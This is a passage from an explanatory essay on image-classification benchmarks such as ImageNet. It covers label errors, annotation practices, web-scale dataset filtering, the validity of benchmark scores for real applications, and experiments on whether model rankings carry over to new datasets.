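multi-label accuracy = (1/n) × Σ [f(xᵢ) ∈ Yᵢ]

Here Yᵢ is the set of all valid labels for picture i, and the bracket is 1 if the model's answer is in that set. The models that Tsipras and colleagues tested were roughly ten percentage points less accurate on pictures with several objects under the usual metric, but the difference almost disappeared under the lenient one.

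The usual metric can also make models look better than they are. Pictures labelled "pickelhaube", a spiked German helmet, often show a soldier whose uniform takes up more of the picture. "Military uniform" is also a category, and most workers chose it as the main object, but models still predicted "pickelhaube". They had probably learned that pictures with both objects usually have the helmet's label. This raises their ImageNet score but would not help a museum that wanted to file each photograph under its most prominent object.

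The new labels also have weaknesses. The workers were again untrained, and they could only choose among labels that a model or the original dataset had suggested. Kisel and colleagues compared several efforts to correct ImageNet's validation set and found that more than one team had checked 57.2 per cent of the pictures. The teams all agreed on only 33 per cent of the set. The original label was correct for nearly 94 per cent of those pictures, though, so most of the problems are with pictures that careful people also label differently.

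Labelling problems can affect researchers' estimates of progress. In *Are we done with ImageNet?*, Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020) collected new labels by a more careful method and found that recent models' gains were substantially smaller on these than on the original labels. This suggests that the models had partly been learning the quirks of the labelling procedure. Beyer and colleagues nevertheless thought the new labels had largely repaired the benchmark.

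### Ecologists check the wild animals

Most people don't know enough to label some categories correctly. ImageNet's challenge list includes 269 kinds of wild animal, over a quarter of the total, and its makers did not consult wildlife experts. For *Bugs in the Data*, Luccioni and Rolnick (2022) had 20 specialists examine all 13,450 validation pictures of these animals. The specialists judged 12.3 per cent of the labels to be wrong. When they were evenly divided, Luccioni and Rolnick counted the label as correct, so the figure may slightly understate the error rate.

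That amounts to about 1,650 pictures, or 3.3 per cent of the whole validation set. The errors are also very uneven. Among birds 7 per cent of labels were wrong, compared with 27 per cent among reptiles, and in 16 categories at least half were wrong. Several causes stand out:

| Category | Wrong labels | What the wrong pictures mostly show | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crane | 22% | Herons and egrets | Similar appearance |
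| Goldfinch (the European species) | 90% | American goldfinches | The same everyday name |
| Kit fox | 92% | Young foxes of other species | "Kit" also means a young fox |
| Leaf beetle | 52% | Other beetles sitting on leaves | A literal reading of the name |

The demand for agreement does not catch such mistakes, because the workers tend to make the same ones. Suppose three people vote independently and each is wrong with probability p. The majority is wrong with probability

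3p²(1 − p) + p³

When three annotators independently decide whether a label fits an image, taking the majority vote reduces errors only if each annotator is more likely to be right than wrong. If each has an error rate of 0.1, as they might for "bus", voting reduces it to 0.028, but if the rate is 0.8, as it might be for a rare animal with a common lookalike, voting raises it to 0.896.

Even correctly labelled pictures may represent a category badly. All the "jay" pictures show jays, but 62 per cent show the blue jay, a North American bird that is one of 49 jay species. Across five categories of fish, 61.6 per cent of the pictures include people, often an angler holding up the catch. The ImageNet score for these categories is therefore weak evidence of how well a model would perform on a biologist's underwater pictures of fish.

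One of the specialists pointed out that some questions have no single correct answer. Whether a bush-cricket counts as a "cricket" depends on where one draws the boundary, and British and American usage differ. A pest-control service and a museum could reasonably draw it differently, but ImageNet's makers had no such user to ask.

Expert checking is expensive but not prohibitively so. Luccioni and Rolnick aimed to pay about $50 an hour and spent nearly $10,000, or about 75 cents a picture. New labels would not fix every error, because many of the animals in the mislabelled pictures belong to no ImageNet category, and somebody would have to find new pictures to replace them.

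### Clients who set the labels

Miceli and Schuessler looked at who gives annotators their instructions, rather than attributing bad labels to the annotators' carelessness or prejudice, as critics often do. In the Lamarr Institute's *Data Annotation for Computer Vision* (2021), they summarise several weeks of observation and interviews that they and a colleague carried out at two annotation companies, one in Argentina and one in Bulgaria.

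The companies' clients chose the labels in advance and wrote the instructions. Annotators followed these exactly and deferred to their managers when a picture was ambiguous. Managers and quality checks then made sure the work met the client's expectations. Miceli and Schuessler conclude that these differences in power influence datasets much more than annotators' personal views do. Training annotators to avoid bias will therefore have a limited effect if they have no say in the categories.

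The researchers studied only two companies and did not measure how often a client's instructions led to poor labels. A client's control can also be an advantage. A bus company that needs to detect wheelchairs should decide what counts as a wheelchair, since it knows what its drivers have to do. Problems arise when someone else later uses the dataset without knowing whose decisions it reflects, so Miceli and Schuessler want documentation to record who chose the labels and why.

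ImageNet's workers had even less contact with the people who set their task. According to Smits and Wevers, about 50,000 workers labelled the dataset over two years. COCO's makers tested their own workers' performance and discarded the labels of those they considered bad. Such checks remove careless work, but they can also penalise workers who have good reason to disagree.

### Web-scale collections and their filters

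The largest recent collections have no category list and no annotators who check each picture. LAION contains about 2 billion images from Common Crawl and DataComp about 1 billion, each paired with text from the web. Developers use them for pre-training, with the text in place of labels. Liu and He note that many collections of this kind do not define a task or even have separate training and test sets.

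Much of the text on the web does not describe the picture next to it, so the makers need an automatic way to discard bad pairs. A common filter uses CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on pictures and their captions. CLIP converts a picture into one list of numbers, u, and a text into another, v. During training, it learns to make the two lists point in similar directions if the picture and text belong together. The filter calculates

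similarity = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

where u · v is the sum of the products of corresponding numbers, and ‖u‖ and ‖v‖ are the lengths of the two lists, treated as arrows in space. The result lies between −1 and 1. The makers choose a threshold and keep only the pairs above it.

Suppose a website has a photograph of a dog on a beach. If the caption were "a brown dog running on the sand", the filter would probably give the pair a high score. It would give a low score to a file name such as "IMG_2041", and removing that pair loses little. But it might also give a low score to "Bella's last summer", which is a good caption for the family who wrote it. The filter favours text that names what is visible, so the captions it keeps resemble category labels.

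CLIP's gaps can also carry over into the filtered dataset. If CLIP misclassifies an unfamiliar kind of soap as food, as the six systems tested by DeVries and colleagues did, a picture correctly captioned "soap" may fall below the threshold. The filter would then remove an example that could have helped a new model recognize such soap. A higher threshold gives cleaner pairs but makes such losses more likely.

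Older benchmarks also influence these collections. Liu and He describe LAION as an attempt to reverse-engineer CLIP's data and reproduce CLIP's "zero-shot" accuracy, which is how well a model names a benchmark's categories without having trained on that benchmark's examples. Dataset makers who judge a collection by such scores have a reason to prefer images and captions that raise the scores, whether or not they suit a particular hospital or farm.

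Web-scale training also makes testing harder. Developers often cannot find out which pictures a model has trained on, so a test set made from existing web pictures may contain some it has already seen. *GeoDE* (2023) avoided this by commissioning new photographs of everyday objects from people around the world. It has 61,940 pictures in 40 categories from six regions, compared with LAION's 2 billion. The pictures have known sources, and the people who took them agreed to their use. According to the paper, the pictures are likely to remain unseen by models only temporarily, since anything published on the web can end up in the next training set.

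## What a benchmark score can and cannot say about an application

A benchmark score can mislead a customer even when the test pictures are new and correctly labeled, because it is an average over pictures that are not the customer's own. Predicting how well a model will do on the customer's pictures requires further assumptions. The dataset's makers can check the assumptions about the dataset in advance, but nobody can check those about the application until there is one.

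### From a score to an expected error

Researchers call the average penalty on a test set, (1/n) × Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ), the empirical error, where f is again the model and ℓ the penalty for a wrong answer. A user cares more about the expected error, which is the average penalty over the whole population that the test images came from:

expected error = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)]

Here X and Y are an image and its label drawn at random from that population, and E is the average over all possible draws. Nobody can observe this number because the population includes pictures that haven't been taken yet.

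Freiesleben and Zezulka give three conditions that together make the empirical error a good estimate of the expected error. The model must be independent of the test images, the images must be independent draws from one population, and there must be enough of them.

The number of images is the easiest condition to check. If a model is right about a share p of n images, the standard error of its accuracy is √(p(1 − p)/n). For a model with 80 per cent accuracy on the ImageNet challenge's 100,000 test images, that is about 0.13 percentage points. For a single category with 100 images and the same accuracy, it is 4 points, so a customer who cares about one category has a much rougher estimate.

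Independence is harder to guarantee for an old benchmark. Researchers used the same ImageNet images for years and kept the model designs that scored well on them, so the designs may partly fit those images. Other researchers have since built new test sets to measure this effect.

No test can directly confirm that the images are independent draws from one population. Even if they are, the estimate holds only for that population. For ImageNet, this means the pictures that the same searches, filters and annotators would have produced if the makers had kept collecting. A hospital's scans or a bus company's video come from other populations, so the formula gives no information about them.

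Binette and Reiter (2024), in *Improving the Validity and Practical Usefulness of AI/ML Evaluations*, recommend defining exactly what to estimate before measuring anything, a practice taken from clinical trials. The definition should cover the population, the metric, how to obtain the data and how to combine the results. Without it, a test can rank the worse of two models higher, which they call a rank reversal.

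One of their examples is software that groups photographs by the person in them. Its usual metric, the F-score, combines precision P (the share of the program's matched pairs that really show the same person) with recall R (the share of the true pairs that it finds):

F = 2PR / (P + R)

Binette and Reiter point out that the F-score tends to fall as the collection grows, in a way that depends on the model. Suppose, for example, that there are ten photographs of each person. A lenient program finds every true pair but also matches one in 100,000 pairs of photographs of different people. A strict program never makes a false match but finds only 95 per cent of the true pairs.

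With 100 people, there are 4,500 true pairs and 495,000 false ones. The lenient program makes about five false matches and has the higher F-score, 99.9 per cent against 97.4 for the strict one. With 10,000 people, there are 450,000 true pairs and nearly 5 billion false ones. The lenient program now makes about 50,000 false matches, and its F-score drops to 94.7 per cent, below the strict program's. A family sorting holiday pictures and a newspaper sorting its archive could therefore need different programs, even though their tasks sound the same.

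### Four steps from a score to a decision

Freiesleben and Zezulka compare benchmarks to psychological and educational tests. A good exam result supports a conclusion about a student's ability only if the exam covered the right material, and a benchmark score supports a conclusion only under similar conditions. They divide the reasoning from score to conclusion into steps, each with its own conditions, and follow the measurement theorist Michael Kane in comparing these steps to the spans of a bridge. If one span fails, the whole bridge may be useless.

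| Step | Conclusion | Conditions | What the application must supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalization | The model has a similar error on further images from the same source | Independent model; random sample; enough images | A target population to compare with that source |
| Extrapolation | It has a similar error on other relevant benchmarks | Results hold up across related tasks and image sources; scores on one metric are informative about others | A limit on which alternatives are relevant |
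| Conceptualization | It has a similar error on the task as described in words | The benchmark captures the task; the images represent the categories; the metric reflects success | The distinctions and appearances that matter |
| Decision | People should act on the model's output in a certain way | The rule for acting reflects gains and losses, is fair across groups and has no harmful wider effects | A purpose, the people affected and the costs |

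Freiesleben and Zezulka also describe a predictability step for researchers who want to know whether any model could do better. A buyer can usually skip it. They present the conditions as sufficient but not strictly necessary, so weaker conditions may be enough for a modest conclusion.

The bus company that wants to detect passengers who need a wheelchair ramp can use these steps. To extrapolate, it has to know how the model performs in other relevant conditions, which it can list: its own cameras, its own stops, rain, darkness and crowds. If someone claims instead that a model is good at image classification in general, essentially all versions of the task are relevant, Freiesleben and Zezulka write, and no one can test them all.

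The ability a benchmark tests depends partly on its metric. The ImageNet challenge let a model make five guesses per picture and counted the answer as correct if the label was among them. Freiesleben and Zezulka imagine a picture labelled "miniature schnauzer". A model that guesses "miniature schnauzer", "tiger", "pirate", "shovel" and "fan" gets full marks. A model that guesses two other breeds of schnauzer, an Irish terrier, a mailbox and a street sign gets none, although all its guesses are plausible for a dog sitting in a street.

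Whether this metric is reasonable depends on the use. A photo library that suggests five keywords to its users is still useful if a few are silly, but a bus driver needs a single answer about the ramp.

The decision step requires a rule, such as alerting the driver whenever the model's confidence that it sees a wheelchair exceeds 60 per cent. The company has to weigh the harm of missing a passenger against that of a false alarm, check that the rule works for different kinds of wheelchair, and consider whether frequent false alarms would lead drivers to ignore the alerts. The makers of a general dataset can't do any of this for the company.

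A benchmark's conditions can therefore hold even if it was built without a target application. ImageNet may happen to resemble someone's pictures very closely, but its makers can only check the conditions that concern the dataset itself, such as its size. Freiesleben and Zezulka also stress that interpreting a score and acting on it need separate justification. A score can be a sound measurement of performance on ImageNet and still be a poor reason to buy a model.

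### Two models for a wildlife camera

Which model is better can depend on the application. In an invented example, a nature reserve wants software to sort pictures from motion-triggered cameras into nine kinds of animal and a tenth category, "no animal", for pictures triggered by grass in the wind. Model A correctly sorts 95 per cent of the pictures in each animal category but only 60 per cent of the empty ones. For Model B, the figures are 90 per cent and 85 per cent.

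Suppose a benchmark has the same number of pictures in every category, as the ImageNet challenge does. Each category then counts for a tenth of the score:

A: 0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 60 = 91.5 per cent

B: 0.9 × 90 + 0.1 × 85 = 89.5 per cent

Model A wins. But if 70 per cent of the reserve's own pictures are empty, the result is very different:

A: 0.3 × 95 + 0.7 × 60 = 70.5 per cent

B: 0.3 × 90 + 0.7 × 85 = 86.5 per cent

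The general formula is

accuracy in use = Σ πₖ aₖ

where πₖ is the share of category k among the pictures in use and aₖ is the model's accuracy on that category. If w is the share of empty pictures, model A leads by 5 − 30w percentage points. Model B is therefore better whenever more than a sixth of the pictures are empty.

This calculation assumes that each model is as accurate within each category at the reserve as it was on the benchmark. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, use the term label shift for such a situation, where the shares of the categories change but the pictures within each category come from the same distribution as before. Their motivating example is medical diagnosis during an epidemic, when many more patients have the disease but it still causes the same symptoms.

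If the assumption holds, the reserve can even estimate the share of empty pictures without labelling any. Suppose that on the benchmark model B answers "no animal" for 85 per cent of the empty pictures and 2 per cent of the animal pictures, and that at the reserve it gives this answer for 60.1 per cent of all pictures. Then

0.85w + 0.02(1 − w) = 0.601

and w is 0.70. Lipton and colleagues prove that a method of this kind works for many categories, even with an inaccurate model, as long as different mixtures of categories lead to different mixtures of answers. Researchers are still improving such estimates. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) reports better results than an established method on MNIST and CIFAR-10, a benchmark of tiny pictures in ten categories. Both are general-purpose datasets, so the results do not show how often the assumption holds in real applications.

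It could easily fail at the reserve. The benchmark's empty pictures might show bare ground in daylight, while the reserve's show long grass at night. The figures of 60 and 85 per cent would then no longer apply, and changing the weights could not correct them. A real example of a category whose appearance changed is the bridegrooms from Hyderabad, whom an ImageNet model labelled "chain mail".

So far, every mistake has counted equally. At the reserve, a mistake on an empty picture may waste a few seconds of a ranger's time, while a mistake about an animal may lose a rare sighting. If the second kind costs 20 times as much as the first, the order changes again:

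| Per 1,000 pictures at the reserve | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes on the 700 empty pictures | 280 | 105 |
| Mistakes on the 300 animal pictures | 15 | 30 |
| Total mistakes | 295 | 135 |
| Total cost, if a mistake about an animal costs 20 times as much | 580 | 705 |

Model A is now the better choice, as it is whenever a mistake about an animal is more than about 11.7 times as bad as one about an empty picture. Model A also scored higher on the benchmark, but only by coincidence, because the score didn't account for how bad each kind of mistake is.

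A more careful calculation would also consider which wrong answer the model gives. Mistaking a leopard for a lion at least leaves the picture in a folder that someone may look through, while labelling it "no animal" may lead a ranger to delete it. The expected cost per picture is

expected cost = Σᵢ Σⱼ πᵢ × P(answer j | category i) × c(i, j)

where c(i, j) is the cost of answering j when the correct category is i. The reserve can estimate the shares and costs, but it also needs the model's probability of each wrong answer, which overall accuracy does not reveal.

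Hand (2006), in *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress*, cites an earlier review in which most comparisons of classification methods treated all errors as equally serious. He calls this choice arbitrary and suspects it is rarely appropriate. He also argues that small gains in accuracy may disappear once researchers allow for uncertainty about the seriousness of different errors, category definitions and the population.

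To show how small the later gains often were, Hand took ten datasets at random and compared a simple linear method from the 1930s with the best published result. He calculated the share of the possible improvement that the simple method had already achieved:

share = (m₀ − m_L) / (m₀ − m_T)

Here m₀ is the error from always guessing the most common category, m_L is the simple method's error and m_T is the best method's. The share was at least 85 per cent for nine of the ten datasets and just under that for the other. On one dataset, always guessing the most common category gave an error of 76 per cent, the simple method 8.3 per cent and the best method 1.4 per cent, for a share of 91 per cent. But the simple method made nearly six times as many mistakes as the best one, which could matter a lot if mistakes have serious consequences.

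Image recognition has since improved far too much for Hand's explanation to account for the gains. The best error rate in the ImageNet challenge fell from 28.2 per cent in 2010 to 3.57 per cent in 2015. His warning still applies to models whose scores are a point or two apart, such as A and B on the equally weighted benchmark.

In his reply *Elaboration on Two Points*, Holte (2006) describes what he calls an important exception: researchers can compare two models across all possible category shares and costs, even if they don't know which ones will apply. In the wildlife example, this means reporting that B has the higher accuracy above one sixth, rather than naming a single winner. If one model were more accurate in every category, it would stay ahead whatever the shares, provided that accuracy within each category stayed the same. Makers of a general benchmark can therefore help users they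 don't know by publishing results for each category.

### Can a finite dataset measure general visual ability?

The claim that a model has general visual ability is broader than the claim that it is better than another model for a nature reserve, and Raji and colleagues argue that no dataset can support it. They compare ImageNet to the museum in a 1974 *Sesame Street* book, where the Muppet Grover visits a collection of "everything in the whole wide world". The museum has one room for carrots and another for things that can tickle you. At the end, Grover opens a door marked "Everything Else" and finds himself outdoors.

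ImageNet's makers described it as the most comprehensive and diverse coverage of the image world, and Fei-Fei Li later called the project an attempt to map the entire world of objects. Raji and colleagues object that the dataset's WordNet categories are not based on any theory of what visual ability consists of, and that its pictures and labels reflect particular places, years and people.

Raji and colleagues conclude that such benchmarks lack construct validity, meaning they do not measure the ability they are said to measure. They do not think a larger dataset would help, because no dataset can cover everything. They want benchmarks for concrete, well-defined tasks, and they want broader abilities studied with other methods, such as audits, error analysis and tests designed to find weaknesses.

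The finite size of a dataset matters less to this argument than the museum comparison suggests. A poll of a thousand people can represent millions of voters because the pollsters know who the voters are and can sample them at random. No one has an equivalent list of everything that counts as seeing, so the population is undefined. A benchmark for the reserve's cameras would also be finite, but the argument does not apply to it because its population can be defined.

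Psychologists measure broad abilities with finite tests, and they have ways to check those tests. Scores on two tests of the same ability should agree (convergent validity), while scores on tests of different abilities should agree less (discriminant validity). *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) applies these checks to 56 AI benchmarks by comparing how they rank the same models. It first excludes four benchmarks whose rankings mean little because the best model is barely ahead of the median one, and four more whose results depend on formatting.

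Comparing how benchmarks rank the same models can reveal that a benchmark's name is misleading. If two tests of "object recognition" ranked models in very different orders, they could hardly be measuring the same ability. Similar rankings are weaker evidence that the tests measure the same thing, since the rankings on two datasets collected from Flickr may be similar simply because the pictures are. So researchers would still need a theory of general visual ability to know what the tests should cover.

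Raji and colleagues also draw on Wagstaff's *Machine Learning that Matters* (2012), which argues that the same percentage can mean different things in different fields. An accuracy of 80 per cent may be enough for botanists classifying irises, but someone deciding whether to eat a wild mushroom may need 99 per cent or more.

Even within a single benchmark, errors that count equally can differ in how much harm they would do in an application. ImageNet's 1,000 categories include hen-of-the-woods, a fungus that people eat, and gyromitra, which can be deadly. Confusing the two lowers a model's score by the same amount as confusing two breeds of terrier.

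A system with a low score can also be useful. Wagstaff praises one for detecting when babies are short of oxygen during birth. It could have detected only half the cases early enough for doctors to intervene, with false alarms in 7.5 per cent of the other births, but its developers considered this good enough to start work on clinical trials. A leaderboard would not show why 50 per cent might be useful here when 80 per cent might be dangerous for classifying mushrooms.

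Researchers rarely explained what their results meant for an application. Wagstaff surveyed 152 papers from a leading machine learning conference in 2011. Of the 148 that included experiments, only one interpreted its results in the context of the field the data came from. The survey is old and covers a single year.

### Comparing methods without approving a use

Defenders of benchmarks accept much of this criticism. In *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks* (Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems), Hardt lists the main objections and comments, "All of this is true." He still credits competition on benchmarks with most of the field's advances. In his view, benchmarks contribute to science mainly by ranking models, and these rankings carry over to other datasets much better than the scores do.

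Koyejo similarly argues in *Compass and certificate* that a researcher can use a benchmark as a compass, to see which changes improve a model, without using it as a certificate that the model is ready for service. Evaluation theorists call the first use formative evaluation, which helps people improve something during development, and the second summative evaluation, which judges the finished product.

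A misleading benchmark score does different harm when it guides development than when it is used to approve a model for an application. A misled developer wastes some time and computing power. If a bad model goes into service because of its score, other people suffer the consequences, and they usually had no say in the test. Koyejo cites interviews in which people of all kinds reported using benchmarks to compare models. Academics found public benchmarks suitable for tracking research progress, but people working on products and policy often thought them inadequate for important decisions.

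In Koyejo's view, critics such as Raji and colleagues attack benchmarks as certificates, while researchers defend them as compasses. This explains part of the dispute, since Raji and colleagues explicitly accept that benchmarks are useful. But they also object to treating a score as progress towards general visual ability. That is a claim about direction, so some of their criticism applies to benchmarks as compasses.

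The evidence about rankings supports the claim that a method which does well on ImageNet will probably do well on other collections of photographs. Raji and colleagues' argument does little to weaken this claim, because the claim does not depend on a definition of general ability. Their argument does count against concluding that the method is good at seeing in general or good enough for a particular use. A ranking cannot establish either conclusion, since the best of several models may still be useless.

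A reserve choosing between two models falls between these cases. Stable rankings across benchmarks help somewhat, especially if one model is far ahead. But rankings can be the same on several benchmarks because they all give the categories equal weight. The two wildlife models would then rank in the same order on all of those benchmarks but in the opposite order at the reserve.

Koyejo and Hardt also both describe limits on using benchmarks as a guide. Hardt explains that developers now train models on huge amounts of web data, so one model may beat another only because it has seen more material that resembles the test. He compares such a model to a weaker student who prepared better for the exam. On benchmarks that combine many tasks, adding even a few weak models to the comparison can change the ranking of the best ones.

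The amount of training data also influences which method wins. *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (Dotan and Milli, 2020) describes two hypothetical models, one better with little data and the other with a lot. ImageNet's millions of pictures favoured deep learning, a family of methods that usually needs large datasets and powerful computers. Deep learning won the 2012 ImageNet challenge, and Dotan and Milli argue that this victory also encouraged researchers to test models under the conditions that suited deep learning best.

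The model that ranks first on ImageNet might therefore not be the best one for a clinic with 200 scans of a rare disease. Pre-training weakens this objection, but the clinic would then need to compare pre-trained models after adapting them, and a ranking of models trained and tested on ImageNet does not measure that.

### What researchers report about their models

*Evaluation Gaps in Machine Learning Practice* (Hutchinson, Rostamzadeh and colleagues, 2022) examines how researchers test models and whether the results would help someone choose one for an application. It distinguishes learner-centred evaluation, which assesses a learning method, from application-centred evaluation, which predicts what will happen when people use a model in a particular setting. It compares application-centred evaluation to asking whether a glass is good, which depends on whether a toddler will drink from it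 or the host wants to impress a guest.

They sampled 200 papers from leading conferences, half on language and half on vision. The vision papers comprised 75 from the general conference CVPR, from 2019 to 2021, and 25 from the 2021 meeting of MICCAI, a medical imaging conference. Of the 200 papers, 195 evaluated a model, including 98 of the vision papers:

| Vision papers | CVPR | MICCAI | Total |
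|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluated a model | 73 | 25 | 98 |
| Used test data from the same distribution as the training data | 72 | 25 | 97 |
| Used test data from a different distribution | 21 | 4 | 25 |
| Reported statistical significance | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| Reported error bars or a similar measure | 6 | 10 | 16 |

At least 24 of the vision papers must have used both kinds of test data. About three quarters had no test on data from elsewhere, so their results support only the generalization step. None of the CVPR papers tested whether the difference between two models was statistically significant. The medical papers tested for significance more often, but only four of them tested a model on data with a different distribution, as scans from another hospital might have.

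The most common metrics also leave out details that a user would need. In 38 vision papers, researchers used a metric from the "area under the curve" family. Many models give a confidence rather than a yes or no, so the user has to choose a threshold above which to act. These metrics combine results across many thresholds, including some that no sensible user would choose. The bus company would use only one threshold, and the model with the best combined result might not be the best at that threshold.

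Another 31 papers used metrics of overlap, which compare an outline drawn by the model with one drawn by a person. A common version is

overlap = TP / (TP + FP + FN)

where TP is the area in both outlines, FP the area only in the model's and FN the area only in the person's. Suppose a model outlines exactly half of a tumour and misses the rest. Its overlap is 0.5. Another outlines the whole tumour and an equal area of healthy tissue, and its overlap is also 0.5. A doctor planning radiotherapy would certainly want to know which of these had happened. Accuracy, used in 29 papers, has a similar weakness, since it does not distinguish false alarms from missed cases.

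Hutchinson and colleagues divided the papers among themselves for coding, and they describe their study as small. It shows what researchers published up to 2021, but not how companies test their products privately. It also doesn't show that the researchers did anything wrong. Most of them wanted to compare learning methods, and testing on data like the training data is a reasonable way to do that. The problem arises when a developer uses the same tests to decide whether a model suits an application.

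Such a developer relies on a chain of six assumptions, according to Hutchinson and colleagues:

- only the consequences of using the model matter, and not how its makers obtained the data or treated the annotators;
- the setting can be reduced to the model's inputs, its answers and the correct answers;
- once the model has answered, it no longer matters which input the answer was for;
- benefits and harms can be expressed as numbers and averaged over everyone;
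- all mistakes are equally bad;
- the test data give a good estimate of accuracy in use.

Their example is an app that helps blind people identify the groceries in their kitchens. Confusing two shapes of pasta is a minor nuisance, but confusing a safe product with one that contains an allergen could be fatal. The app may also fail most often on unusual products, which would mainly affect people who cook less common dishes or need a special diet. And blind users' pictures may differ from those in the test set in lighting, focus and framing. A developer who knew only the model's accuracy on well-framed product photographs could not tell how serious any of these problems would be.

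## Experiments on whether benchmark results carry over

Researchers have tested Hardt's claim that rankings of models carry over to other datasets much better than scores do. They took models developed on ImageNet and tried them on new pictures of the same objects, on other categories, and on images collected for a practical purpose. The claim holds up well for photographs from the web, but much less well for images of diseased leaves and eye scans.

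### New pictures of the same categories

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, repeated the procedure used to build ImageNet's validation set as closely as they could. They took Flickr pictures from about the same period, gave crowd workers the original instructions, and chose ten pictures for each of the 1,000 categories. They then used these 10,000 pictures to test dozens of models, from a method that predates deep learning to the best models of 2018.

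Every model did worse, typically by 11 to 14 percentage points. AlexNet, the deep learning model that won the 2012 challenge, fell from 56.5 to 44.0 per cent, and the model with the best original score fell from 82.9 to 72.2. The order hardly changed, though. The model that had ranked first came third and the one that had ranked fourth came first, both with about 72.2 per cent. A straight line describes the relationship well:

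new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2

On this line, a model that scores ten points higher on the old images scores about eleven points higher on the new ones. This was surprising because years of reusing the old images could have given later models a lead that would shrink on new ones.

Recht and colleagues divide the change in a model's error into three parts:

E(S) − E(S′) = [E(S) − E(D)] + [E(D) − E(D′)] + [E(D′) − E(S′)]

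Here S and S′ are the old and new test sets, D and D′ are the populations they came from, and E is the error on each. From left to right, the brackets stand for adaptation to the old pictures, a difference between the populations, and chance. With 10,000 pictures, chance explains only about one percentage point. Results from a single model are not enough to separate adaptation from a difference in populations, but adaptation should have shrunk later models' lead over earlier ones on the new pictures, and the lead grew. Recht and colleagues therefore think the new pictures are slightly harder, though they concede that adaptation may have inflated every model's old score by about the same amount.

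They also showed how easily a dataset maker can change the difficulty without meaning to. From the same pool of pictures they built two more test sets, using stricter rules about how many workers had to accept a picture:

| Rule for choosing pictures | Average share of workers who accepted them | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Match the acceptance rates of the original pictures | 73% | −11.8 points |
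| At least 70% of workers accepted the picture | 85% | −3.2 points |
| The ten most accepted pictures in each category | 93% | +2.1 points |

The team checked the labels in all three sets by hand. The rule for selecting pictures still changed average accuracy by about 14 points, roughly the gap between the weakest and strongest networks developed after AlexNet. An ImageNet score therefore depends heavily on how typical pictures had to look for workers to accept them, and pictures from a bus company's cameras are not filtered this way.

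Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of how the order can survive such changes. Each classifier has a skill s, and the difficulty of the pictures follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Then

accuracy = Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1))

where Φ is a function that rises steadily from 0 to 1. Harder pictures raise μ and lower everyone's accuracy, but the more skilful classifier always stays ahead. They present this as an illustration rather than an explanation. It assumes a single kind of skill, so it cannot describe a case where one classifier is better with street scenes and another with leaves.

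Shirali and Hardt (2023), in *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION*, departed further from the original procedure. They searched LAION's captions for ImageNet's category names and collected 822,000 pictures in 915 of the 1,000 categories, without anyone choosing the pictures by eye. Models trained on ImageNet were 5 to 12 percentage points less accurate on this dataset, LAIONet, than on ImageNet. Their accuracy fell another 5 to 10 points when categories were weighted by their frequency in LAIONet instead of equally.

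In almost two thirds of the categories, LAIONet's pictures were more varied than ImageNet's, and the models did worse in those categories. Shirali and Hardt attribute this to the selection process, because ImageNet's annotators saw each picture and could favour typical ones, while a caption gives much less information about what a picture looks like. The new pictures were not harder in every sense, since CLIP's accuracy on the two datasets differed by only about two points, but CLIP had helped to select the pictures, which may have given it an advantage. Freiesleben and Zezulka report that the ranking of models on LAIONet was again stable.

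Another test set, ObjectNet, deliberately varies the viewpoint, background and rotation of its objects. *ImageNot* (Salaudeen and Hardt, 2024) reports that the accuracy of standard ImageNet models drops by 40 to 45 per cent on ObjectNet. A household robot will see many chairs from behind or lying on their side, so this figure is probably a better warning for its makers than the drop of 11 to 14 points.

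### Other categories

Few users need exactly ImageNet's categories. Developers usually fine-tune a pre-trained model, which means continuing its training on labelled pictures from the new task. Kornblith, Shlens and Le (2018), in *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, tested 16 networks on 12 other datasets, including pictures of food, cars, aircraft, pets and textures. They trained the networks in three ways and calculated the correlation between the results and ImageNet accuracy, where 1 would mean a perfect straight-line relationship.

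| Training on the new dataset | Correlation with ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|
| Keep the network's features and train only a final classifier | 0.99 |
| Fine-tune the whole network | 0.96 |
| Train the same design from scratch | 0.55 |

Kornblith and colleagues calculated these correlations on log odds, log(p/(1 − p)) for accuracy p, because a gain of one point means much more at 98 per cent than at 50. Before calculating the correlations, they averaged each network's results over the 12 datasets. Averaging reduces the effect of variation in single datasets, so a developer with one dataset should expect a weaker correlation.

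Training from scratch gave a correlation of 0.86 on the larger datasets, but only 0.29 on the seven with fewer than 10,000 training images. The correlation of 0.99 came from networks that Kornblith and colleagues had trained on ImageNet themselves, all with the same settings. When they instead used the versions that developers can download, the correlation for fixed features was low and not statistically significant. Some of these published networks had been trained with techniques that changed ImageNet accuracy by less than a percentage point but made the features much worse for other tasks. Fine-tuning the whole network largely removed this problem.

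Salaudeen and Hardt built ImageNot as a more demanding test. In earlier comparisons, the new data had shared something with ImageNet, such as its categories, source or annotation method, or researchers had reused the trained models. Salaudeen and Hardt chose 1,000 WordNet categories that are not in ImageNet and used a program to pick 1,000 pictures for each from LAION based on their captions. No person checked the labels, and many are wrong. A classifier could tell which of the two datasets a picture came from 97 per cent of the time.

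They then trained nine network designs from scratch on ImageNot, from AlexNet to designs of the 2020s. They set the same limit on adjusting each design's settings, so that they could not keep tuning until the expected order appeared. Accuracy ranged from about 40 to 60 per cent, compared with 57 to 85 on ImageNet, but the nine designs ranked in the same order on both datasets. The relative improvements also matched, with the best design right about one and a half times as often as AlexNet on each dataset.

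The ImageNot result is the best evidence in favor of general benchmarks. If researchers had spent the 2010s competing on ImageNot instead of ImageNet, they would probably have arrived at the same model designs, despite ImageNot's arbitrary categories and noisy labels. Salaudeen and Hardt conclude that a benchmark may not need clean labels to rank models reliably. They apply this conclusion only to comparing methods, not to measuring what a model can do.

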